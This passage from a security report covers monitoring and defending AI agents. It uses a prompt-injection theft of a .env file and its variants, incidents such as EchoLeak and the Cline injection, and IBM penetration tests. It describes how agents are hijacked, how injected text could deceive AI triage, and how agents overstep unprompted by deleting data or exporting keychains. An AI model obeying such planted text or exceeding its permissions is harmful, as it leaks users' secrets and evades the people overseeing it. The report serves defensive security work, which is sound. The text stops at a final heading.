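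Removing sensitive content from prompts before storage helps, but Microsoft's *Announcing protected Gen AI content in Azure Monitor Application Insights* (2026) acknowledges that this is costly at scale and "will never be 100% effective". The only certain protection is not to collect prompts, and the next best is to restrict who can read them. Microsoft now puts prompts, replies and tool calls from monitored applications in a separate table, AppGenAIContent, which administrators can lock. It suggests giving a small security or compliance team permanent access and developers temporary access for a particular incident.

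In OpenTelemetry, the event that carries the chat history is off by default, and each company chooses whether to turn it on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* notes that a company can store the event separately from the traces. Scalzi recommends turning on "prompt evidence collection" in Defender to give analysts excerpts of users' exchanges with agents. Microsoft says it redacts sensitive information from these excerpts, a claim Scalzi repeats with some doubt.

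Another option is to store a hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. An analyst who has found a malicious prompt can use its hash to find exact copies elsewhere. But changing one character of the prompt changes the hash, and nobody can recover the original text from the hash.

Keeping everything in a locked table for a few weeks, and only the other fields after that, is probably a better compromise than keeping the full text only when a detector flags it. Keeping only flagged text discards the attacks the detector missed, which are the ones an investigator most needs. Even with the locked table, the full text will be gone if the company discovers an attack months later.

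Stored text also gives investigators more evidence. If a poisoned tool result led an agent to send out data, a log that includes tool results would contain the poisoned text, although an analyst would still have to find it among thousands of harmless results. Anthropic's warning that the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call", with no signal to find afterward, applies to logs that record only API calls.

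### Logs that an agent can alter

If an agent's log is a file in the developer's home folder, a hijacked agent can delete lines from it. It may also be able to turn off the exporter or stop the collector.

A hijacked command could also add false events to the logs. OpenAI's published settings send Codex's logs to a collector on the same computer over an unencrypted connection, and they show no login. The same settings' network rules let Codex interact with services on that computer. Unless the collector checks who is sending, a hijacked command might be able to send it a record of an approval that never happened. OpenAI also puts these log settings in an ordinary configuration file rather than the requirements file that users cannot override, though it may well protect them in some other way.

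The best defense is to create records where the agent can't access them and move them off the computer immediately. A gateway on a separate server does this for prompts, and an egress proxy does it for connections. The account that sends records to the SIEM should be able to add them but not change or delete them. The agent's account should have no rights in the SIEM, or the agent could erase evidence of its actions, as the patching agent erased the firewall logs for an insider.

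Companies can also make tampering visible with a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old record breaks every later link. But someone who controls the logging software can rebuild the whole chain unless a copy of the latest hash or the key for signing it is kept elsewhere, as with Tracekit Box's separate signer. Even an intact chain proves only that nobody has changed the records since they were added, because false events can also be chained and signed.

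Sentinel's shared table has a column for the agent's "thought process", but a model under an attacker's influence may write a false reason there. The proxy's record that a connection went to drop.example.net doesn't depend on what the model writes. If the proxy records a connection with no matching tool call in the agent's log, the analyst has found either a gap in the instrumentation or a sign of tampering, and both need investigating.

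## Detection and response in SIEM and XDR platforms

Once the records reach a SIEM or XDR platform, software must pick out the few that matter and an analyst must decide what to do about them. Microsoft Defender XDR now supports this work for AI agents. Microsoft labels its agent protection a preview, so features may change before general release. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* also describes the protection for agents on Windows computers as a public preview.

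### From alert to incident in Defender

In the .env example, Defender detects the hidden instruction in the documentation page and raises an alert called "Suspicious AI prompt injection". In block mode, the alert's severity ranges from Low to Critical, and Defender notifies the developer in the agent's terminal and through Windows. In audit mode, the alert is only Informational.

Microsoft uses the lower severity so that analysts can see what Defender would have blocked without treating every detection as an active threat. But a theft can then succeed while the only alert about it has a severity that many SOCs filter out. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few devices, reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks, and extending audit mode to more devices before blocking anything. A company that follows this plan needs someone to read the Informational alerts until blocking is turned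 on.

Defender then correlates alerts by grouping related ones into one incident. Correlation software generally looks for alerts that are close in time and share an account, a computer or an address. Defender might group the prompt injection alert with an alert about a connection to the attacker's server, since both involve the same laptop. If the attacker uses a stolen cloud key an hour later, the cloud service's alert may contain only the key's account and the attacker's address. An analyst would probably have to link that alert to the incident by hand.

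The incident graph shows the accounts, computers and agents involved, and what else the attacker could reach from them. The alert shows the affected agent and the process tree, a diagram of which program started which. In *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, pisinger says an investigator should also check what the agent had read and whether any process, file or network activity followed anyway. Even in block mode, an earlier tool call may have done damage before Defender detected anything. pisinger examined Defender's components on a working computer but did not trigger a block, so these notes don't show how well Defender detects attacks.

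Microsoft warns that if the Microsoft 365 connector isn't connected, Defender still blocks suspicious actions by Copilot Studio agents, but the alerts and incidents don't appear in the Defender portal. An attacker could then make repeated blocked attempts without the SOC finding out. Coverage also varies by type of agent. All agents managed through Agent 365 get a common set of detections and blocking rules. Copilot Studio agents get extra blocking and alerts, while agents built with Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, get only extra alerts.

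### What each response stops

An analyst who confirms an attack has several ways to respond, and each leaves something for the others to deal with.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's session | Further tool calls in that session | Programs the agent started, and injected text saved in its memory |
| Disable the agent's identity | New sign-ins by that agent | Access tokens it already holds, which often last about an hour |
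| Revoke tokens and replace keys | Further use of stolen credentials | Data the attacker has already copied |
| Isolate the computer | Its connections to other systems | Agents on a supplier's servers, and stolen keys used elsewhere |

If the attacker has the .env file, replacing the passwords and keys in it is the most urgent step because the attacker can use them without the agent. It is also the hardest step to do from a security platform. Someone has to replace a database password in the database and a payment key at the payment company, then update every program that uses them. A company that doesn't know what was in the file has to find out first.

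A coding agent that runs under the developer's account has no identity of its own to disable, so responders can only end the session or lock out the developer. For agents in Microsoft's directory, Datadog Security Labs explains how to disable or delete an agent's identity, and how to do the same to its blueprint, the template from which a company creates agents. If an attacker has stolen the blueprint's credentials, disabling one agent isn't enough.

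An agent may also have created another way into the system. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* covers an agent that increases its own privileges and then establishes lasting access. Before closing such an incident, the analyst needs to check which accounts, permissions and credentials the agent created.

D365Hub's *Agent 365* describes another option: an analyst can revoke a user's session and force a password reset directly from the Defender incident. This is the right response to a stolen account, but it may accomplish little after a prompt injection, because the attacker never had the user's password and the reset doesn't change the keys in the .env file.

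Isolating a laptop is the least targeted option. Defender keeps its own connection to the laptop, so the investigation can continue, but the developer can't do much work. If the only copy of the agent's messages is on the laptop, analysts should save it before ending the agent's session.

### What the other platforms block

CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks sell competing platforms, and all three say their products can block agents as well as report on them.

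| Product | What it can block | What it reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Falcon AIDR | Copilot Studio tool calls; prompts and tool activity in Claude Code | Each check, with the user and session for Claude Code | Announced as available in July 2026 |
| SentinelOne Prompt AI Agent Security | Insecure use of MCP servers; business data going to outside applications | The MCP servers that a company's agents use | Introduced in March 2026 |
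| Palo Alto Networks Cortex XDR One | Actions that violate policy, before they run | Agents, MCP servers, plugins and models, with risk scores; a history of each session | Unveiled in October 2026 |

CrowdStrike is the most specific about where its product can intervene. For example, the product can stop a prompt containing a password before Claude receives it. Customers can combine the results with endpoint, identity and network records in CrowdStrike's SIEM. Like Microsoft, CrowdStrike advises customers to start with monitoring and reporting and turn on blocking later.

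SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne, Snyk introduce new tools for securing AI agents* (2026) says SentinelOne's tool can also deal with an agent that gains unauthorized access to an internal system. SentinelOne also advertises an 80% reduction in "data noise," meaning the unnecessary data its SIEM has to process. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure false alarms.

Cortex XDR One adds Palo Alto Networks' agent controls to its XDR product. Small language models on each computer examine scripts, even without an internet connection. Frontier's *Palo Alto Networks Cortex XDR One Makes AI Agents an Endpoint Security* (2026) found no price or exact release date in the company's disclosures and no independent evidence that the controls work. Customers can also buy the agent controls separately, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Agentic Endpoint Security (AES)* (2026).

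*Cortex XDR One Takes On Cisco AI Defense* (Mills, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks' own testing found up to 95% fewer false positives. This is a best case, and a percentage reduction means little without the starting number. In the earlier example of a million checks a day, cutting 10,000 false alarms by 95% would leave 500, and only about one alert in 54 would be real.

None of these announcements gives a detection rate, so a buyer can't use them to rank the products. A buyer would learn more by testing the products on its own agents, particularly by planting an instruction and checking whether each product stopped the resulting action or only reported it.

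### Why coding agents look like intruders

The largest published count of agents' alerts comes from Intezer, a company that sells automated alert investigation. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million SOC alerts from Intezer's customers. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, were related to AI. Intezer published the results in August, and The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) republished them in September. Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts into three groups:

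| Group | Meaning | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a detection | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Genuine risk | Unsafe activity without a confirmed attack | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise or an attacker's operation | 0.02% | 15 |

None of the roughly 15 real attacks came through a company's own agent. Most were phishing emails that used well-known AI brands, such as a fake invitation to a Gemini advertising workspace. The category is not clearly defined, though. Fishbein's examples of real attacks include a case in which the code editor Cursor copied secrets from a computer's memory, probably while trying to fix a bug.

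The noise comes largely from detection rules written before AI agents were in use. Intruders open command shells, search for stored passwords, download programs and set up network tunnels. Few office workers do these things, so rules that flag them used to work reasonably well. Coding agents do all of them in normal use. In one case, OpenAI's Codex started a Windows shell, looked for an unused network port on the same computer and launched a Python program. The endpoint software reported a possible reverse shell, a connection that lets an intruder control a computer remotely.

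Installing an agent can itself trigger a security alert. Anthropic's genuine desktop installer set off a ransomware detection rule at several companies. For the noisiest detections, between 77% and 99% of alerts were benign.

Agents also weaken one of an analyst's best checks, which is asking whether the user recognizes the activity. If a developer didn't know about a password search on their laptop, an intruder used to be a likely explanation. Now the developer's agent may have run the search without telling them.

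Many of the 4,200 genuine risks involved agents running with permission prompts turned off. One agent exported every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file because it needed a single token. A code editor opened a tunnel that made a developer's computer reachable from the internet. No attacker was involved in either case, but both gave a future attacker something to exploit.

The study counts only alerts, so a theft that set off no detection isn't in the data, and the .env theft could easily be one of those. Fishbein doesn't explain how Intezer identified AI-related alerts or checked the sorting of 73,000 of them. Intezer also benefits commercially from the conclusion that companies face more and more false alarms. The conclusion may still be right, and the installer and shell examples are easy to believe, but the tiny share of real attacks doesn't measure how safe agents are.

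The growth figure is also hard to interpret. Fishbein reports that these alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, to nearly eight times as many, but also gives 685% as the rise in AI's share of all alerts. Intezer was adding customers during the study, which may explain part of any rise in the number of alerts.

Fishbein mainly advises adjusting the noisiest old rules. Ignoring everything that a coding agent starts would hide a hijacked agent, so a safer exception covers only one signed program doing one known thing, such as Anthropic's installer updating itself. Fishbein also recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, partly because this makes their activity easier to distinguish from the user's.

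### Two detection rules for agents

A SOC can write its own rules for the dangerous behavior that remains. A rule for a single event works best when the event is serious whatever the reason for it, such as the keychain export. In plain logic:

1. When a program starts on a company computer,
2. if an AI agent started it, directly or through a shell,
3. and its command exports the whole keychain or copies the memory where Windows keeps sign-in details,
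4. then raise a high-severity alert with the user, the agent, the session and the full command.

This rule would have flagged both the keychain export and the Cursor incident. Both exposed secrets, so the alerts would have been worth investigating even though neither incident was an attack. The rule would miss an agent that copied the same secrets one at a time with a different command.

For cloud agents, Trent offers a ready-made search of Defender's BehaviorInfo table. It returns any record from the last week whose source includes "Defender" or whose title includes a word such as "agent" or "tool". These conditions probably match most of the table. The search is a reasonable way to start exploring, but a SOC would have to narrow it considerably before using it to raise alerts.

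The .env theft needs a different kind of rule, because no single step is unusual for a coding agent. The sequence is more suspicious:

1. An agent reads content from an untrusted source, such as a public web page or an outside email.
2. Within ten minutes, the agent or a program it started opens a file on the company's list of secret files.
3. Within another ten minutes, the same session tries to contact an address that none of the company's agents has contacted in the past 30 days.
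4. If all three happen in that order, raise a high-severity alert with the source, the file and the address. If the connection succeeded, raise the severity to critical.

In the invented log of the theft, all three steps happened within six seconds, the last two a second apart, and the proxy refused the connection. The rule would therefore raise a high-severity alert. It needs the agent's log, the EDR record and the proxy's record, so it fails if any of them is missing or the SIEM can't link them to the same session. The rule also has to tolerate small differences between clocks. If the laptop's clock is two seconds ahead of the proxy's, the file appears to have been opened after the connection.

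Combining the steps cuts the number of alerts sharply. Suppose the company's agents carry out 5,000 tasks a day, of which 60% involve a public web page, 20% a secret file and 1% a new address. Alerting on every secret file would produce 1,000 alerts a day, and alerting on every new address would produce 50. If the three events were independent and always in the right order, alerting only on the full sequence would produce six a day (5,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.01).

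In practice the events aren't independent. When a developer asks an agent to add a new payment service, the agent reads the service's documentation, opens the .env file to find the key and contacts the service for the first time, which is exactly the sequence in the rule. An analyst can usually settle such a case by checking the developer's request, which is another reason to log it.

An attacker can also avoid the rule by sending the file to GitHub, which would not count as a new address at most companies, or by saving an instruction in the agent's memory for it to follow the next day. Widening the time limits or including familiar addresses would catch some of these attacks but would also bring back many of the false alarms.

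### AI triage and injected text in logs

Analysts already have more alerts than they can investigate. In a Prophet Security survey of 250 security professionals, respondents' teams left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) adds that 60% of respondents said an uninvestigated alert later became a serious incident. Prophet Security sells AI triage to SOCs and so has an interest in such findings, but few SOCs would claim to investigate every alert.

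OpenAI uses an AI agent to triage endpoint alerts, making a first assessment of whether each one matters. The agent reads the Codex logs behind each alert, including tool results, and reports to OpenAI's security staff, who decide whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. This is a sensible use of AI because the logs are long and repetitive, and the question is often whether Codex's actions fit the user's request.

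Human review is weaker if people defer to the AI. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, reports that analysts who received a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without its advice. The size of the effect probably depends on the analysts and the AI, but the direction is plausible because a confident summary gives a busy analyst a reason to stop checking.

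Intezer's system goes further than OpenAI's by closing alerts without human review. It automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, escalated 5.4% to an analyst, and flagged the rest for follow-up. It had classified 79.8% as benign, so it must have closed at least 1,400 alerts that it had classified as suspicious or malicious. There may have been good reasons, but Fishbein doesn't give them. If one in a thousand of the closed alerts was a real attack, the system missed about 60 attacks, four times the number Intezer confirmed.

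AI triage also gives attackers a second model to manipulate. In the .env example, the log of tool results contains the documentation page with its hidden instruction. An attacker could add a sentence to that page, addressed to whoever reviews the log, stating that the security team had approved the file transfer as a test. If the triage agent accepted this claim, it would report the theft as expected behavior. OpenAI doesn't discuss this risk in its account, and the attack is an inference from how triage agents work. A language model used as a detector has the same weakness.

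The damage depends on what the triage agent can do. An agent that can only write reports can at worst write a wrong one, but an agent that can close alerts can hide the attack. A triage agent that can also look up web addresses meets all three conditions of Willison's test for data theft.

A SOC can limit the risk by having the model rate an alert's severity twice. The first time, the model receives the developer's request and facts that an attacker can't easily rewrite, such as the file opened and the address contacted. The second time, it also receives the tool results. If the second rating is lower, text from outside the company has lowered it, and an analyst should read that text. The SOC can also prevent the model from closing certain alerts, including those from the sequence rule.

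### Seconds to leak, an hour to respond

Even a perfect triage agent would be too late to stop most automated leaks. The times below come from very different sources, but they differ so much that a rough comparison is enough.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| From the agent's command to the attempted connection, in the invented log | 1 second |
| From the developer's question to the attempted connection, in the invented log | 8 seconds |
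| Deletion of PocketOS's database and backups | 9 seconds |
| Fastest recorded "breakout" by a criminal intruder | 27 seconds |
| Average breakout | 29 minutes |
| Average wait before anyone triages an alert | 56 minutes |

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. Prophet Security's *AI SOC Statistics* collects the two breakout figures, from CrowdStrike in 2026, and the waiting time, from Prophet Security's own 2025 survey. An agent could repeat the eight-second theft 420 times in 56 minutes.

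Automation can speed up the response, but it can't eliminate the delay before the alert. Suppose records take a minute to reach the SIEM and the sequence rule runs once a minute. The alert would arrive between one and two minutes after the connection, by which time the attacker would have the file. An automatic response could still end the session and revoke a cloud key before the attacker used it. Only a control that makes the agent wait, such as a hook in block mode or an egress proxy, can stop the file from leaving.

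A SOC has a better chance of stopping a slower attack. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face started three days before they compromised its systems, so a quick response to the first signs could have prevented most of the intrusion.

Companies have to choose carefully which responses to automate. In Intezer's data, a single detection at one customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict, and the cause was a coding agent setting up its working environment. A rule that isolated a computer after every critical alert would have repeatedly cut off a developer who had done nothing wrong. Attackers could exploit such a rule by planting obvious injections on a popular documentation page, causing companies with the rule to isolate their own developers' computers whenever their agents read the page. Ending the agent's session is a better automatic response because the developer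 loses only a few minutes' work if the alarm is false. Isolating the computer can wait for an analyst unless there is other evidence of an intruder.

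## Which attacks the combined controls stop

Even an automatic response comes a minute or two after the .env file has left, so preventing the leak depends mostly on the controls that act earlier. Suppose the company in the .env example has all the controls. Its hooks and prompt gateway run in block mode, and its command rules determine which commands may run outside the sandbox. The sandbox covers shell commands, only administrators can add to the proxy's list of permitted domains, and the SIEM runs the sequence rule.

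### The .env theft from start to finish

In the table below, "limited" means a control stops some attempts or reduces the damage, and "missed" means it does nothing useful at that step.

| Step | Control | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks about the documentation | Gateway detector and prompt hook | Missed | The question is harmless |
| The agent asks to fetch the page | Tool rules | Missed | Fetching documentation is a permitted call |
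| The page arrives with the hidden instruction | Detector in the hook, then in the gateway | Limited | Detectors recognize some injections and not others |
| The model reads the page | The model's own resistance | Limited | Recent models usually ignore such text, but not always |
| The agent requests a command that reads .env and sends it out | Tool rules | Limited | No allow rule matches, so the command has to stay in the sandbox |
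| The command opens .env | Sandbox | Missed | The file is in the project folder, which the command may read |
| The command connects to drop.example.net | Egress control | Prevented | The address isn't on the list, and the developer can't add it |
| The records reach the SIEM | SIEM and XDR | Recorded | The sequence rule raises an alert a minute or two later |

The proxy is the only control here that stops the theft however the attacker words the hidden text. The detector and the model reduce the number of attacks that reach the proxy, but neither is certain to work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a vendor's benchmark of office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

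The company could also forbid commands from reading .env, but the program the developer is testing often needs the file. Credential masking solves this for keys to web services. It works less well for database passwords, because most database clients don't send their traffic through the proxy.

An attack can continue after the proxy refuses a connection. The model receives an error, but the hidden instruction is still in M, and the agent may try another way out on its next pass. It can make several attempts before the SIEM's alert arrives, so it makes sense to end the session automatically when the proxy refuses a connection.

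The agent might also read the file with its built-in tool instead of a shell command. The passwords then go to the model provider on the next pass, unless the gateway recognizes them and rejects the request. Podala Narasimha lists this among the risks that remain in a well-defended system, because the system has to allow traffic to the model provider.

### Three changes to the attack

Suppose the hidden text tells the agent to upload the file to GitHub, under the attacker's account. Developers need github.com, so it is on the list and the proxy lets the file through. The sequence rule misses the upload because GitHub isn't a new address. A proxy that decrypts traffic could refuse uploads to accounts outside the company. With masking, the attacker would get placeholders instead of the masked data, but would still get everything else in the file. Without either control, the theft succeeds unless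 the detector or the model stops it.

A hidden instruction can also do harm without sending anything out. Suppose the page says that the project's login code must skip a certain check to work with the new version, and the agent makes the change. The sandbox and the tool rules allow the edit because editing the project is the agent's job, and the proxy has no connection to refuse. Only the person who reviews the code can still stop the change. Podala Narasimha accepts that protection against subtly harmful changes depends on the quality of the review.

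The project's version history records the edit, so the company can undo it once somebody notices. Until then, the weakened code may run on the company's servers, where the agent's controls don't apply. A change to a test script can do damage sooner, because the script runs outside the sandbox the next time the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal.

An agent may also have a mail tool, supplied by an MCP server that the mail provider hosts. The agent can read .env with its built-in file tool, which Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover, and use the mail tool to send the contents to the attacker. The message leaves from the mail provider's servers, so it bypasses both the sandbox and the laptop's proxy. A rule on the tool call can prevent this, for example by allowing mail only to colleagues and existing customers.

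Microsoft describes a similar, illustrative attack on an agent built in Copilot Studio. An insider hides instructions in a shared document that make the agent read a file of transactions the insider isn't allowed to open. The agent then tries to email the contents to an outside domain, and Defender blocks the call to the mail tool. Microsoft doesn't say how often such a check fails. In its related scenario about an invoice mailbox, the blocked attack produces only an Informational alert, which many SOCs filter out.

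### Seven kinds of misuse against five controls

The next table assumes that each control is set to block rather than audit and has the default coverage of the products described earlier. An unregistered agent is one that the company's IT department doesn't know about.

| Attack | Gateway detector | Tool rules | Sandbox | Egress control | SIEM and XDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Limited | Limited | Limited | Prevents theft to unlisted sites | Recorded |
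| Indirect injection | Limited | Limited | Limited | Prevents theft to unlisted sites | Recorded |
| Poisoned memory | Limited | Limited | Limited | Prevents theft to unlisted sites | Recorded |
| Malicious MCP server | Limited | Limited | Missed | Missed | Recorded |
| Employee abusing the agent | Missed | Limited | Missed | Limited | Recorded |
| Agent overstepping unprompted | Missed | Limited | Limited | Limited | Recorded |
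| Unregistered agent | Missed | Missed | Missed | Limited | Recorded on company computers |

**Direct injection.** The detector can scan a prompt that a developer pastes in, but the text may read like ordinary setup instructions, as it did in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Tool rules can block particular calls. CaMeL-style data tracking helps little because it treats whatever the user typed as trusted. The sandbox can block commands from accessing credential files if an administrator has listed those files. The proxy stops uploads to unlisted sites, and the SIEM can record the prompt, which makes the attack fairly easy to reconstruct.

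The entries for indirect injection follow from the .env example and its variations. The sandbox did not block the reading of .env, but it would limit an attack on files outside the project. Data tracking helps more here than against direct injection because it can keep a web page from adding a tool call.

**Poisoned memory.** An agent may read a hidden instruction on Monday, save it as a note and load the note on Thursday. A proxy can scan the note as part of M, but hooks that scan only prompts, tool calls and tool results may never check a file that loads at startup. Tool rules can restrict what the agent saves, and they apply to Thursday's harmful call as to any other. Podala Narasimha recommends recording the source of every memory entry, reviewing anything from an untrusted tool result before it goes into memory, and keeping old versions to restore. Discarding the sandbox after each session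 deletes any notes inside it, but not notes stored elsewhere. The proxy treats Thursday's upload like any other. The SIEM has records of both days, but the sequence rule can't connect them because of its ten-minute limits.

**Malicious MCP server.** Anthropic's callback omits a server's tool descriptions, so a detector that relies on it can't scan them. The most useful rule is to allow only approved servers. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway also stores a hash of each tool's description at approval and suspends the server if the description changes. This check would have caught the swapped description in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it can't verify the server's replies, because they differ from call to call.

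The sandbox misses this attack because Claude Code runs local MCP servers with the user's full access. Egress control misses it because a remote server can receive stolen data as input to a permitted tool call. A company can improve both entries by hosting third-party servers itself and blocking their internet access. The SIEM has a record only if the gateway or the agent logs the calls, since many MCP servers log almost nothing.

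**Employee abusing the agent.** Injection detection doesn't help when an employee makes a plain request, because it contains no injection. Tool rules stop only employees who lack permission for the action. The sandbox doesn't stop the agent from deleting firewall logs through another system. Egress control can keep the agent from uploading a customer list to an unlisted site, but the employee may be able to upload it with a browser or a phone. Records are the main protection, provided they name the person who gave the agent its task.

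**When an agent oversteps unprompted**, there is no attacker's text for detectors to find. A narrower token or an approval rule for deletions would have saved PocketOS's database, but someone has to anticipate the dangerous action to set up either one. The sandbox protects files outside the project, and egress control protects only services that aren't on the allowlist. The SIEM receives a record of the action after the damage is done.

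**Unregistered agent.** Gateways, tool rules and sandboxes protect only the agents connected to them. A firewall can block unapproved model providers on the company's network, but it can't block a model that runs on a laptop. EDR records the agent's processes on company computers, though it may not recognize them as an agent. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, which The Paypers reported, 82% of organizations had found agents they didn't know about. The security company Token Security paid for the survey, so the figure may be high.

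### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is a hard test for the table because the customers controlled neither the agent nor the computers it ran on. Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack worked:

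1. The attacker emailed an employee. The instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's injection detector let them through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with other material. The attacker had filled the email with sections on common office topics so that it would match many questions.
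3. Copilot followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information it had, and put it in the web address of an image in its answer. A filter normally removed outside links and images, but it didn't recognize a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. The page permitted images only from listed domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request, and it carried the data to the attacker.

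The employee didn't have to click anything. The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't cite the email as a source. Willison (2025) pointed out that the attack met all three conditions for data theft.

The results match the table's entries for indirect injection, including the exception for permitted sites. The detector missed the email, and the list of permitted domains failed in the same way as in the GitHub variation. Customers had no sandbox or proxy to put around Copilot, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Monitoring would have helped little, because a customer's records would probably have shown only a browser loading something from Teams.

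Microsoft learned of the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the details became public. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so EchoLeak is evidence only that the controls could fail together.

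Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match possible defenses to the steps of the attack. They say a stricter list of allowed image sources would block the automatic leak, which is plausible because the Teams service would not be on it. Their table rests on judgment, however, since they state that they ran no experiments, even though a note to the table mentions "our tests". They also contradict themselves about preventing Copilot from retrieving outside emails when it answers questions on internal projects. They write in the text that this defeats the attack, but their table lists it as failing to stop the leak. The text is more convincing, because Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never retrieves.

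Other supplier-run agents have had similar flaws. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email with hidden text made ChatGPT's research agent send data from a connected Gmail account to an attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company's endpoint records could have contained no trace of the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another way to steal emails and files through Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time with one click. The malicious link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that link filters were unlikely to flag it.

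### Two penetration tests by IBM Research

In a penetration test, a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes two such tests that IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. The paper reports which controls failed but not how often.

One product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, finds the faulty code and proposes a fix. The testers had its source code and a separate copy of the service to attack, although they believe a determined outsider could have worked out much the same information. They mainly asked what someone could do who was only able to file a bug report. The assistant started work when a project's owner tagged the report, and the controls then failed one after another:

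- **Human approval.** The testers hid instructions in parts of a report that GitHub doesn't display, so an owner could tag a report that looked harmless. The product's developers had treated the tag as consent to everything the agent did.
- **The model.** When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often believed the report. An attacker could invent an error message and so influence the proposed fix, much like the harmful code change in the second variation.
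- **Tool rules.** The assistant could run only listed commands, but some of those could start other programs.
- **Sandbox and egress control.** From inside the container, the testers opened a connection to their own server. They also reached storage that held copies of other projects.
- **Monitoring.** It flagged nothing, because the activity came from a trusted internal service and not from an outside address.

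The other product let customers build chatbots and run their own Python code. When the testers asked the model to write code that would open a connection to them, it output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Customers could also run code through a testing page that didn't involve the model. The container had no limits on outgoing connections and kept data from earlier sessions.

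Both products left outgoing connections open, although egress control is the strongest defense against theft in the table. Blocking those connections would have stopped the testers from reaching their own server, but not from influencing the proposed fixes. The tests are good evidence that nominally having every layer provides little protection, but weaker evidence about carefully configured systems. The developers have had the findings since 2025.

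### Incidents in 2026

The best-documented attack of 2026 on a deployed agent involved Cline, a coding tool with about five million installations. From December 21, 2025, Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing a report. The report's title went directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

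In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) tested an attack on a copy of the Cline project. The model ran the planted command every time. An attacker could then put altered files in a cache that the nightly release process also used, and steal the credentials for publishing Cline.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, got no useful reply and published it on February 9. Cline removed the agent the same day and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public index of JavaScript packages. On February 10, an anonymous sender warned that the stolen credentials still worked, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. A week later, somebody used the npm token that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another agent. That version was available for about eight hours.

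Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the intruder used the flaw Khan had found. Khan only presumes this, and the security advisory that the AI Incident Database quotes mentions a compromised token but not how the intruder got it.

A simple rule denying the agent shell access would have blocked the route that Khan demonstrated, and the agent didn't need a shell to sort bug reports. The agent's own GitHub permissions were already narrow, but the shared cache gave it a way into the release process. Monitoring could also have helped. Using only public records, Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly releases between January 31 and February 3. Cline could have avoided the unauthorized release during its response by checking that the old token no longer worked.

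An incident at Alibaba Cloud shows why approving a tool's supplier is not enough. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December the company's official command-line tool returned error messages instructing AI agents to provide the user's login name, the address of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The developer who discovered the messages traced them to Alibaba Cloud's genuine domain, which had a valid certificate.

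Alibaba Cloud called the messages a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The tool isn't an MCP server, but here too a list of approved suppliers would have let the messages through. Only a detector, a refusal by the model or a limit on what the agent was allowed to send could have kept them from working.

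Agents also do a great deal of damage without an attacker. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public incident records for the security vendor Cyera and found 344 cases of harm relevant to companies between September 2023 and May 2026. Of these, 188 involved no outside attacker. In the largest specific group, with 65 cases, an agent deleted data or code. In another case, an agent at Amazon Web Services deleted and rebuilt part of a live system, causing an outage of about 13 hours.

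These counts are rough. An AI model sorted the cases before a manual review, and the three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total. Dramatic failures are also more likely to be reported publicly. Still, a company that spends its whole budget on injection detectors would be unprotected against all 188 cases. PocketOS recovered partly from a three-month-old backup stored elsewhere. Such backups aren't in the table, but they help whatever caused the deletion.

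### Whether layers multiply protection

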